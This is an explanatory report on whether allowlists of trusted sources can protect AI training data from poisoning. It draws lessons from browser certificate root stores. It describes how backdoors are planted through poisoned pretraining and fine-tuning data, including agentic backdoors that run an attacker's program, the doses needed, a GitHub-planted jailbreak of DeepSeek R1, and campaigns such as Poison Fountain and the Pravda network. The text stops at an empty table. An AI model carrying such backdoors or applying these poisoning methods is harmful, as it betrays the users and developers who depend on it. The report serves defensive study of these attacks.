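# Can allowlists of trusted sources protect frontier AI training data from poisoning?

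## Training data, poisoning and the browser's list of trusted authorities

A large language model acquires its abilities by learning to predict trillions of words of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and no developer can read more than a small fraction of it before training. In data poisoning, someone exploits this by planting material in the training data to make the finished model behave as they want. One possible defence is an allowlist, which names the only sources from which the developer will accept data.

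The internet already depends on an allowlist of this kind. Every web browser relies on a root store, a list of the certificate authorities (CAs) it trusts to vouch for the identity of websites. Browser and operating-system makers have kept these lists since the mid-1990s. They decide which CAs to admit, require audits, and remove CAs. Root stores have a longer record of attack and repair than any other list of trusted parties on the internet, so they are the obvious place to look for controls that might also work for training data.

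### From web pages to a trained model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Building the corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit updates periodically. These details come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, both of which European law now requires.

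Software then extracts the text, stripping out page code, menus and advertisements. The extractor's settings determine whether the comments under a newspaper article end up in the same document as the article. If they do, strangers' words enter the training data under the newspaper's name.

Developers then filter the data. Google's paper on the first Gemini models, reposted as HackerNoon's *Gemini*, describes filtering with both simple rules and classifiers, which are models that score each document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names two cleaning methods: classification and deduplication, which removes copies and near-copies.

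The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how much weight to give each kind of text. The Gemini engineers trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to choose the mixture for the large model. They also raised the share of domain-relevant data towards the end of training. A source, and any poison in it, can therefore influence a model far more than the source's share of the web would suggest.

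Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists instruction-tuning data (requests paired with good answers), reinforcement-learning data (material for training by reward) and human-preference data (people's choices between answers). Much of this data never passes through a crawler, so even the strictest allowlist of websites would not filter it. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic buys some from labelling services and paid contractors. OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of office work, and generated synthetic data with its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. NVIDIA likewise distils solutions and translations from strong "teacher" models.

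### What developers disclose about their sources

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must publish a summary of its training content on an official template (European Commission, *General FAQ*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this rule on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, November 2026) reports that California also requires high-level summaries, under a law that the developer xAI is challenging in a federal appeals court.

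Three of the European summaries give a fair picture of what the public can learn.

| Developer and model | Public datasets named | Crawled sites, by type | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Academic, patent and technical repositories; legal and government resources; document-sharing and community sites; regional portals | Partners, private datasets, user data, vendors, synthetic data |
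| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | Technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and maths sites | Licensed and private datasets, user data, synthetic data, acquired physical texts |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Educational, government, legal and research sites | Private datasets, user data, synthetic data, material from its own business and workforce |

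OpenAI and Anthropic each report training on more than ten trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. OpenAI crawled the web for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026 and gathered other data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release, so any vetting of the newest data had to be done within those four weeks.

The template has a box for the most relevant domain names crawled. Anthropic listed types of site and said they include top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net, which does little to identify the sites. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by early August, and no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most providers that used Common Crawl did not state which release, so outsiders cannot look up which pages were included.

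By December, the tally in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 public summaries of training content, with 46 more apparently missing. The summary for GPT-6 Astra earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the top grades went to developers of open models such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method behind the grades. They measure disclosure, so a poor grade doesn't indicate that a model has been poisoned.

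The three companies' silence about poisoning also reveals little, because the European Commission's template has no box for security against planted text. The Commission designed it to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. In their answers, the companies describe crawling the web widely, honouring opt-outs and filtering what remains. None describes accepting web pages only from approved sites. They may give some sources special treatment internally, but nobody outside can check.

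### What an attacker might want

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) sorts attacks on models by purpose, and a developer would notice some kinds of successful attack much more easily than others.

An attacker may want a worse model, one that reasons badly or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage and think ordinary capability tests would expose it fairly easily. Another attacker may want to change what the model claims, for instance to make it favour a government. Banerjee and Aarne rate systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion, again because standard evaluations tend to detect it. That seems right for a bias across all of politics, but it is much less convincing for a false claim about one company or one minor historical event, which standard evaluations are unlikely to cover.

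Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored coding model might write insecure programs when a request contains a certain phrase, and sound ones otherwise. The model behaves normally in tests that lack the trigger, and the developer can't practically try every possible phrase. This makes inspecting the finished model unreliable, which is more reason to control its training data. Planting a backdoor can take little poisoned data; Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough.

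They treat poisoning of pretraining data and of post-training data as the main routes of attack. The two need different defences because anyone with a website can try to get poisoned text into a pretraining corpus, while an attacker targeting post-training data may need a job with a contractor, a compromised vendor, or an account whose conversations the developer uses for training.

### Allowlists, blocklists and filters

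A blocklist accepts every source that isn't on it. OpenAI uses something close to one, treating the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when it decides which websites to exclude. This can work against established offenders, but not against a domain that an attacker registered last week, because no one has had time to report it. An allowlist keeps that domain out until someone decides to let it in. Leaving a source off the list by mistake then means losing good text rather than admitting poison.

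Unlike an allowlist, a quality filter selects documents by their content, regardless of their source, so it accepts a well-written page from an unknown site and rejects a garbled page from a university. These filters are good at removing junk, but they can miss poisoned documents that are well written.

"Source" can mean several things, and how much an allowlist guarantees depends on which of them it lists. The most natural entry is a domain. Listing a domain comes close to listing its writers when the site's staff write everything on it, but when the site hosts other people's work, it means trusting the host to vouch for what its users post. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek's R1 model trained on that text, and users could then get past its safeguards.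 Few developers would leave GitHub off a list of useful domains. The document-sharing and community sites in the European summaries raise the same difficulty.

Listing individual pages is stricter, but a page can change after it is approved and before a crawler collects it. The developer can avoid this problem by saving a snapshot of the approved version and training on that. Listing authors would be closer to what a developer wants, but much of the web has no reliable record of who wrote what, and an attacker can take over a trusted writer's account.

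An allowlist can also consist of whole datasets, in which case it may exclude very little. A developer that approves five datasets, one of them Common Crawl, has let in a large part of the web. With a vendor, the developer gets a contract and someone to hold responsible, though it may never learn which of the vendor's workers wrote a given example. All three companies in the table also train on some users' conversations with their products, and nobody can vet millions of users one by one.

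### One browser connection, step by step

The browser's allowlist has a much narrower job. Suppose someone opens their bank's website. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Certificate Root Stores*, describe the check that follows, which takes a fraction of a second:

1. The bank's server sends a certificate, a document that binds the bank's domain name to a public key and carries the signature of a CA. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key, which it never reveals.
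2. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate has not expired. It then has to verify the signature, and for that it needs the CA's own public key.
3. The signer is usually an intermediate CA, so the server sends the intermediate's certificate as well. That one carries the signature of another CA, and the browser verifies it in the same way. There may be several links.
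4. The chain must end at a root certificate. Its owner signed it itself, which proves nothing, so the browser accepts it only if the same certificate is already in the root store on the user's device.
5. If it is there, the connection goes ahead. If not, the user sees a warning.

The layers exist partly for safety. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* that a root CA keeps its signing key in a physically secure place with no internet connection and leaves the everyday issuing of certificates to the intermediates.

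A root program is the set of rules and staff behind a root store. Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google run the main ones; Google's Chrome browser used to rely on the operating system's store but now has its own. No government or treaty body oversees these programs, and they disagree on whom to trust. When Purushothaman and colleagues compared stores in 2022, Microsoft's held 432 root certificates, Apple's 159 and Mozilla's 158. Only 123 of the 503 distinct certificates appeared in all three. The disagreement mattered little in practice, since only 27 of the roughly 585,000 trusted website certificates in their sample were trusted by just one of the three companies. A few large CAs that all three companies trust issue most of the certificates people encounter.

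Even certificate authorities (CAs) that issue few certificates are dangerous, because any CA in the store can, in principle, issue a certificate for any website, including sites that have never dealt with it. A single rogue CA could therefore impersonate the bank. A data allowlist has a similar weakness, because a cookery site on the list can publish a page about banking, and the model will train on that page unless the developer restricts what each source may supply.

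### Who is speaking, and what they say

An important limit of the comparison is that a basic website certificate involves no judgement of what the site publishes. Grindal and colleagues describe the product of the certificate system as reliable authentication of the *identity* of whoever holds a public key. For a basic certificate, a CA checks who controls the domain name, so a fraudster who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it without the CA breaking any rule.

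Control of a name is also easy to test, because the applicant either can or cannot make a requested change to the domain. Software now completes the whole exchange in under a minute, as Lenny Zeltser notes in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. When a CA gets it wrong, the domain's owner can point to a certificate they never requested. But a developer who puts a source on a data allowlist is vouching for its content, including content not yet written, and no test can check that in a minute. A planted page may contain no false statements, and its harm may show only in the model that trains on it.

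When a crawler connects securely to a listed domain, certificates give fairly good assurance that it has reached the real site and that nobody altered the page on the way. They don't protect against anything that happened before the page left the server, such as a stolen password, a careless moderator or an editor who took a bribe.

Zeltser argues that the web's system survived a decade of failures because outsiders can see which certificates exist, certificates expire quickly, and browser makers punish CAs that misbehave. He thinks the same methods strengthen any system in which one party delegates trust to another. Package repositories, from which programmers download one another's software, are his closest example to training data because they also distribute strangers' work. Signatures there can show who published a package, but someone still has to read the code to judge whether it is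 safe. The way root programs manage the organisations they trust is the part of the certificate system most worth borrowing for training data, because the check that a CA runs on an applicant has no counterpart for a paragraph of text.

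## How much poison a list must keep out

How strict an allowlist must be depends on how much poison it takes to harm a model. If an attacker had to supply one token in every thousand, a list could admit some bad pages and still protect the model, because the good text would outweigh them. But most of the evidence since 2025 suggests that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, whatever the size of the corpus, so a list that blocks 99% of an attacker's pages may still let enough poison through. The evidence is thinner for the most damaging attacks, which seem to need more poison.

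### The first measurements

Researchers first measured the dose of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used clean post-training data to turn the models into chatbots.

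They tried four attacks:

- Denial of service made the model write gibberish when a trigger appeared.
- Context extraction made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private material.
- Jailbreaking made it comply with harmful requests.
- Belief manipulation needed no trigger and made the model favour one product, or one false claim, over the alternative.

All the attacks except jailbreaking still had a measurable effect after post-training. Denial of service was the strongest, producing gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. It still clearly worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data.

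Those shares are small, but in a large dataset they amount to a lot of text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), and 0.1% of that is 15 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so 0.001% always meant a million tokens, and their experiment could not show whether the share of poison mattered or the amount. If the share matters, collecting more text would make developers safer.

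### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the training data ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and used three random seeds for every combination, training 72 models in total.

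The backdoor was again denial of service. The team measured it by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model's predictions. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no visible protection.

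The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. (The paper's abstract gives the smallest corpus as 6 billion tokens, which is the half-length run of the smallest model.)

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but the backdoor's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the German backdoor's success rate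 above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The team also looked for formulas that fit these results. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises log log *n* by only about a quarter. In pretraining, they found no dependence on dataset size. They caution that many formulas would fit the same range of data, so neither result is safe to extend far beyond that range.

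None of the 72 models went through realistic post-training, and the experiments tested only simple backdoors. Both limits matter a great deal to a developer. Anthropic describes the near-constant number as a finding about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model that writes gibberish after a strange phrase is a nuisance that users would notice.

There is also some evidence that post-training can remove such backdoors. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the German backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 examples. But the training targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker wants can't count on targeting it so well.

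### A backdoor that acts

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more harmful backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent would issue a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's program on the user's machine. The researchers used the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in sizes of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Then they put it through three stages of clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

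One kind of trigger was everyday text that could turn up in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives average success after all post-training for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

| Model size | Everyday trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Everyday trigger, per try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, per try |
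|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of test prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can wait while many people use the agent, but 50.9% is the better number for a single request. Chance also affected the results, since the three 1.7-billion-parameter models differed only in their random seed but ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-try measure.

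Ordinary testing would not have exposed the poisoning. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and command-line skill. After post-training, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt contained no trigger.

A share of 0.1% is still about 100 million tokens here, so Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare trigger and a single seed. Success over 32 tries fell from 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), then was 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The rise at the lowest dose is probably noise. The effect looks real, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no malicious commands, but it is weak, with the agent running the command in 0.07% of individual tries.

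In five further runs by Hu and colleagues, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, 250 documents had no effect. This may not contradict Souly and colleagues, whose documents were much longer. Based on the shares Hu and colleagues report, their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens. That is less than a third of the tokens in the 100 documents that had already failed for Souly and colleagues.

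The 2,500-document run is a fairer comparison, because its 500,000 tokens are close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. Yet the poison barely worked on the agent, so 250 documents are not enough for every attack. The agent had a harder behaviour to learn and also went through full post-training, and the experiments do not show which of these made the difference.

### Fixed count or share

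Even where a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size, that number depends on the attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples, whatever their share of the training data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750. These papers don't give developers a safe level of poisoning, but they do suggest that adding clean data is a poor defence.

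Diluting poison with clean data can make it more effective. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a backdoor failed when all 30,000 training examples were poisoned and worked best when 30% were, succeeding 58.7% of the time. This result comes from an unusual kind of fine-tuning data and may not apply to pretraining.

The best evidence for dilution comes from research on memorisation. Wei and colleagues inserted passages, biographies and test questions, up to 256 times each, into training sets of either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, then trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on them. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised the inserted text less strongly. But the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one, and from fewer copies.

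So more data weakens the effect of a fixed number of copies, and a larger model strengthens it. Souly and colleagues mostly increased both together, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Their half-length and double-length runs changed only the amount of data and showed little difference, but those runs reached only about 40 tokens per parameter, while Wei and colleagues reached about 500 with their smaller model. A small model trained on a very large corpus may therefore need more poison than the fixed count implies. This evidence is only suggestive, because remembering a passage is different from learning to respond to a trigger.

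The amount of poison that matters also depends on when it appears in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Text inserted only in the last quarter was memorised better than the same text spread throughout. If backdoors behave the same way, a developer should apply the strictest list to the data used last. Developers such as Google also raise the share of selected material at that stage.

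For an attacker who simply wants to make the model worse, share is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. Halder and colleagues prove that if the damage depended smoothly on the poisoned share, *a* would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. Their theory attributes this to the importance of rare examples in language. It gives exponents below 2, so damage falls more slowly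 than in the smooth case as poison becomes rarer. The damage still falls towards zero, so a larger clean corpus protects against this attack.

An allowlist can reduce the number of poisoned documents without reducing their share of the training data. Suppose an attacker scatters 1,000 poisoned documents evenly across the web, and a list keeps a tenth of the web but picks sources no better than chance. The list removes nine-tenths of both the poison and the clean text, so the poison's share stays the same and the list gives no protection against general damage. But only about 100 poisoned documents remain, which was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. A list that is easy to get onto could be worse than none, because an attacker who knows the list could put all 1,000 documents in approved sources. All of them would then remain, and their share would be ten times what it would have been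 with no list.

### From 13 billion parameters to the frontier

The largest corpus in these poisoning experiments had 260 billion tokens, while Llama 3's had 15 trillion. If a frontier corpus has about 15 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.0000028% of it, or one in 36 million. The table shows how much the answer depends on which measure still applies at that scale.

| Dose assumed to carry over | Poison needed in 15 trillion tokens | Equivalent documents of 1,680 tokens |
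|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, from Souly and colleagues | 420,000 tokens | 250 |
| 0.00016%, the same dose as a share of their largest corpus | 24 million tokens | 14,000 |
| 0.001%, for denial of service in Zhang and colleagues | 150 million tokens | 89,000 |
| 0.1%, the main dose in Hu and colleagues | 15 billion tokens | 8.9 million |

One person could write the poison in the top row. Producing the amount in the bottom row would take a large operation, and a developer would have a fair chance of noticing millions of similar documents from a few sources.

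Several results suggest that larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' main runs, which kept the corpus and the poison the same, attack success rose with every step up in model size. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen et al. tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. The trend isn't universal. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted comments caused shifts in belief that faded after instruction tuning, and faded more in larger models.

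Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but acknowledge that they could not afford to test this. They point out that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that nobody knows how that phase affects poisoning. The gap in scale is also large, since going from 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion is a 58-fold increase, while Souly and colleagues' standard runs spanned a 22-fold range.

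For simple backdoors, it seems prudent to assume that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, not a fixed share of the training data. If that assumption is too pessimistic, the developer loses some useful text, but wrongly assuming a fixed share could leave a backdoor in a widely used model. For backdoors that make an agent act, the evidence doesn't yet support any particular number. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers test this directly by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which survive to the finished model.

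### One bad source among many

A few hundred documents fit easily inside a single source, so one compromised source could be enough. Suppose an allowlist has *k* sources, and each has an independent probability *c* of carrying a working dose of poison into the corpus. One source stays clean with probability 1 − *c*, and all of them stay clean with probability (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

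1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 1,000 sources and a 0.1% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%.

| Chance per source | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | 10,000 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the 0.1% is not based on any measurement. The table shows how reliable each source on a long list must be. With 1,000 sources, keeping the overall risk at 5% would require each source to fail no more than about once in 20,000 training runs.

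Some sources are less secure than others, and an attacker will look for the weakest. If 999 sources each have a 0.01% chance of failing and one badly run forum has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 28%. Dropping the forum lowers it to 9.5%. Finding and removing the worst few sources can do more good than making all the others slightly safer.

Sources also don't fail independently. Many sites share a hosting company, an owner or publishing software, so one break-in can reach all of them. Suppose the 1,000 sources sit on 100 platforms, ten to a platform, and each platform has a 0.1% chance of failing as a whole. Each source is as likely to fail as before, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 63% to 9.5%, though any failure now affects at least ten sources.

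A cap on how much each source may supply would also have to apply to whatever the sources have in common, such as a shared platform. If poisoning a model takes 250 documents and no source may supply more than 25, the attacker needs ten compromised sources. If 1,000 sources each have an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of ten or more being compromised is about one in nine million. With the shared platforms, one break-in compromises all ten, and the risk is back to 9.5%.

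A cap that strict is also unworkable for whole websites, because a thousand sources limited to 25 documents each would yield 25,000 documents, and a frontier corpus needs billions. A looser cap, such as 1% of the corpus, would allow 150 billion tokens from one source, more than 350,000 times the dose in Souly and colleagues' experiment. To be useful, a cap has to apply to something much smaller than a site, such as a single account or the pages added since the last review. It would then limit an intruder or a new contributor without discarding most of the source.

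The same calculation applies to browser makers, but with much smaller numbers. Mozilla's root store held 158 root certificates in 2022, some of them belonging to the same organisation. If each had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 15%. A small staff can also get to know every organisation on a list that short. A developer could shorten a data allowlist by approving only a few very large platforms, but each entry would then cover the work of millions of strangers, and the chance that at least one of them plants poisoned data would be far above 0.1%.

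## What a list keeps out and what it costs in data

The best argument for an allowlist is that it works even when nobody can recognise the poison. A site an attacker has just set up contributes nothing to the training data, however convincing its pages are. The attacker has to get a source approved or break into one already on the list, and both are harder than putting up a website. Since a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple backdoor, making each one hard to place helps a great deal.

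### Poison Fountain

Some people are already trying to get bad text into training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code. Its operators ask website owners to feed this output to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes their stated aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

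In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service and checked 322 by hand. They found that 68% contained at least one error, such as broken logic, an invented fact or a misused programming function. Otherwise the output looked like ordinary code and technical writing.

They then ran it through the filtering pipelines of several open datasets. StarCoder2's pipeline, which is built for code, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. For text, C4's pipeline kept 50.8%, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%. Most of the removals came from a single formatting rule, which rejected genuine technical documentation even more often, so even the strict pipelines weren't detecting the errors.

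Very little of this material seems to have reached a crawl. Common Crawl stored 14 pages of it between January and June 2026, all from the developer's own site. The researchers found one independent deployment, and Common Crawl had no record of it. They could only look for deployments that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the number may be higher. They didn't train a model on the output, so its effect on models is unknown.

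They also could not check whether any of the 14 pages had entered FineWeb, because the version they searched ends before Poison Fountain began. They found one page in it from Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in endless linked pages of generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they searched, so roughly one in 36 passed FineWeb's filters.

An allowlist would have excluded all of these pages, since no developer would knowingly approve the sites they came from. It would be less effective against Poison Fountain if that project worked as intended, because the project recruits people who already run websites. If the owner of a listed site joins, the poisoned data will come from an approved domain.

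### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a much larger operation. It consists of about 150 pro-Russian websites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites write little themselves. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counted more than 3.7 million articles, which reused material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

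Much of the alarm about the Pravda network concerns chatbots that search the web while answering, which is a different problem from poisoned training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes the manipulation to training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

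AI tools that search the web can repeat a falsehood within hours, long before any model could train on it. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who posted a made-up ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a hoax about Donald Trump's death that reached DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. An allowlist for training data would not have stopped either falsehood unless the developer also applied it to search results.

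The one-in-three figure is also disputed. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Nearly all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and had not been successfully manipulated.

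The best evidence on training data comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed them, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023.

It instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model completed one article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising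 them, so a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't prove that a model trained on it.

At 500 tokens a page, forty thousand pages would be 20 million tokens, or about 0.00013% of a frontier corpus of 15 trillion. That is less than a seventh of the smallest share of poisoned data that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested for shifting a model's beliefs. But Pravda's articles could be most of what has been written on an obscure subject, so the network may still influence what a model learns about it.

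A blocklist can't keep up with an operation like the Pravda network, which keeps adding domains, as NewsGuard points out in Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. An allowlist excludes the new domains automatically, but it doesn't exclude their claims when those appear on listed sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that contributors to Wikipedia, which almost any allowlist would include, had cited Pravda sites as sources.

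### How much text comes from the open web

An allowlist that excludes Pravda also excludes every honest site nobody has vetted. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents.

A developer using a list could keep some of the 97%, because Common Crawl collects text from good publishers as well as bad ones. The developer can take a newspaper's pages from it and discard the rest. Deciding what to take is difficult. Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its most frequent domains include Blogspot and WordPress, where a single decision would admit or exclude a huge number of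 unrelated writers.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) shows how little text a strict rule can leave. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a notice of an open licence, which lets anyone reuse the text. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. Their figures imply that about 15 billion tokens remained after filtering. Most of the loss came from the licensing rule, so a list based on trust could keep far more. The project also shows that a small team was able to check 1,000 domains, though only for one fairly simple fact.

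Good sources are also becoming harder to crawl. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older web dataset. Another 5% comes from sites that block crawlers outright, and the best-maintained sources are over-represented among those sites. A developer who adds such a source to an allowlist may still have to pay for it.

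### Models trained only on chosen sources

The Common Pile is the best available test of what a model loses without the general web. It draws on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, code, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. After filtering, it contains roughly 460 billion tokens of distinct text, based on the sizes Kandpal and colleagues report. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, and repeated many of the sources to reach those totals.

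The table compares these models, called Comma, with models of similar size trained mostly on ordinary web text. The scores are percentages. MMLU tests academic knowledge, HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
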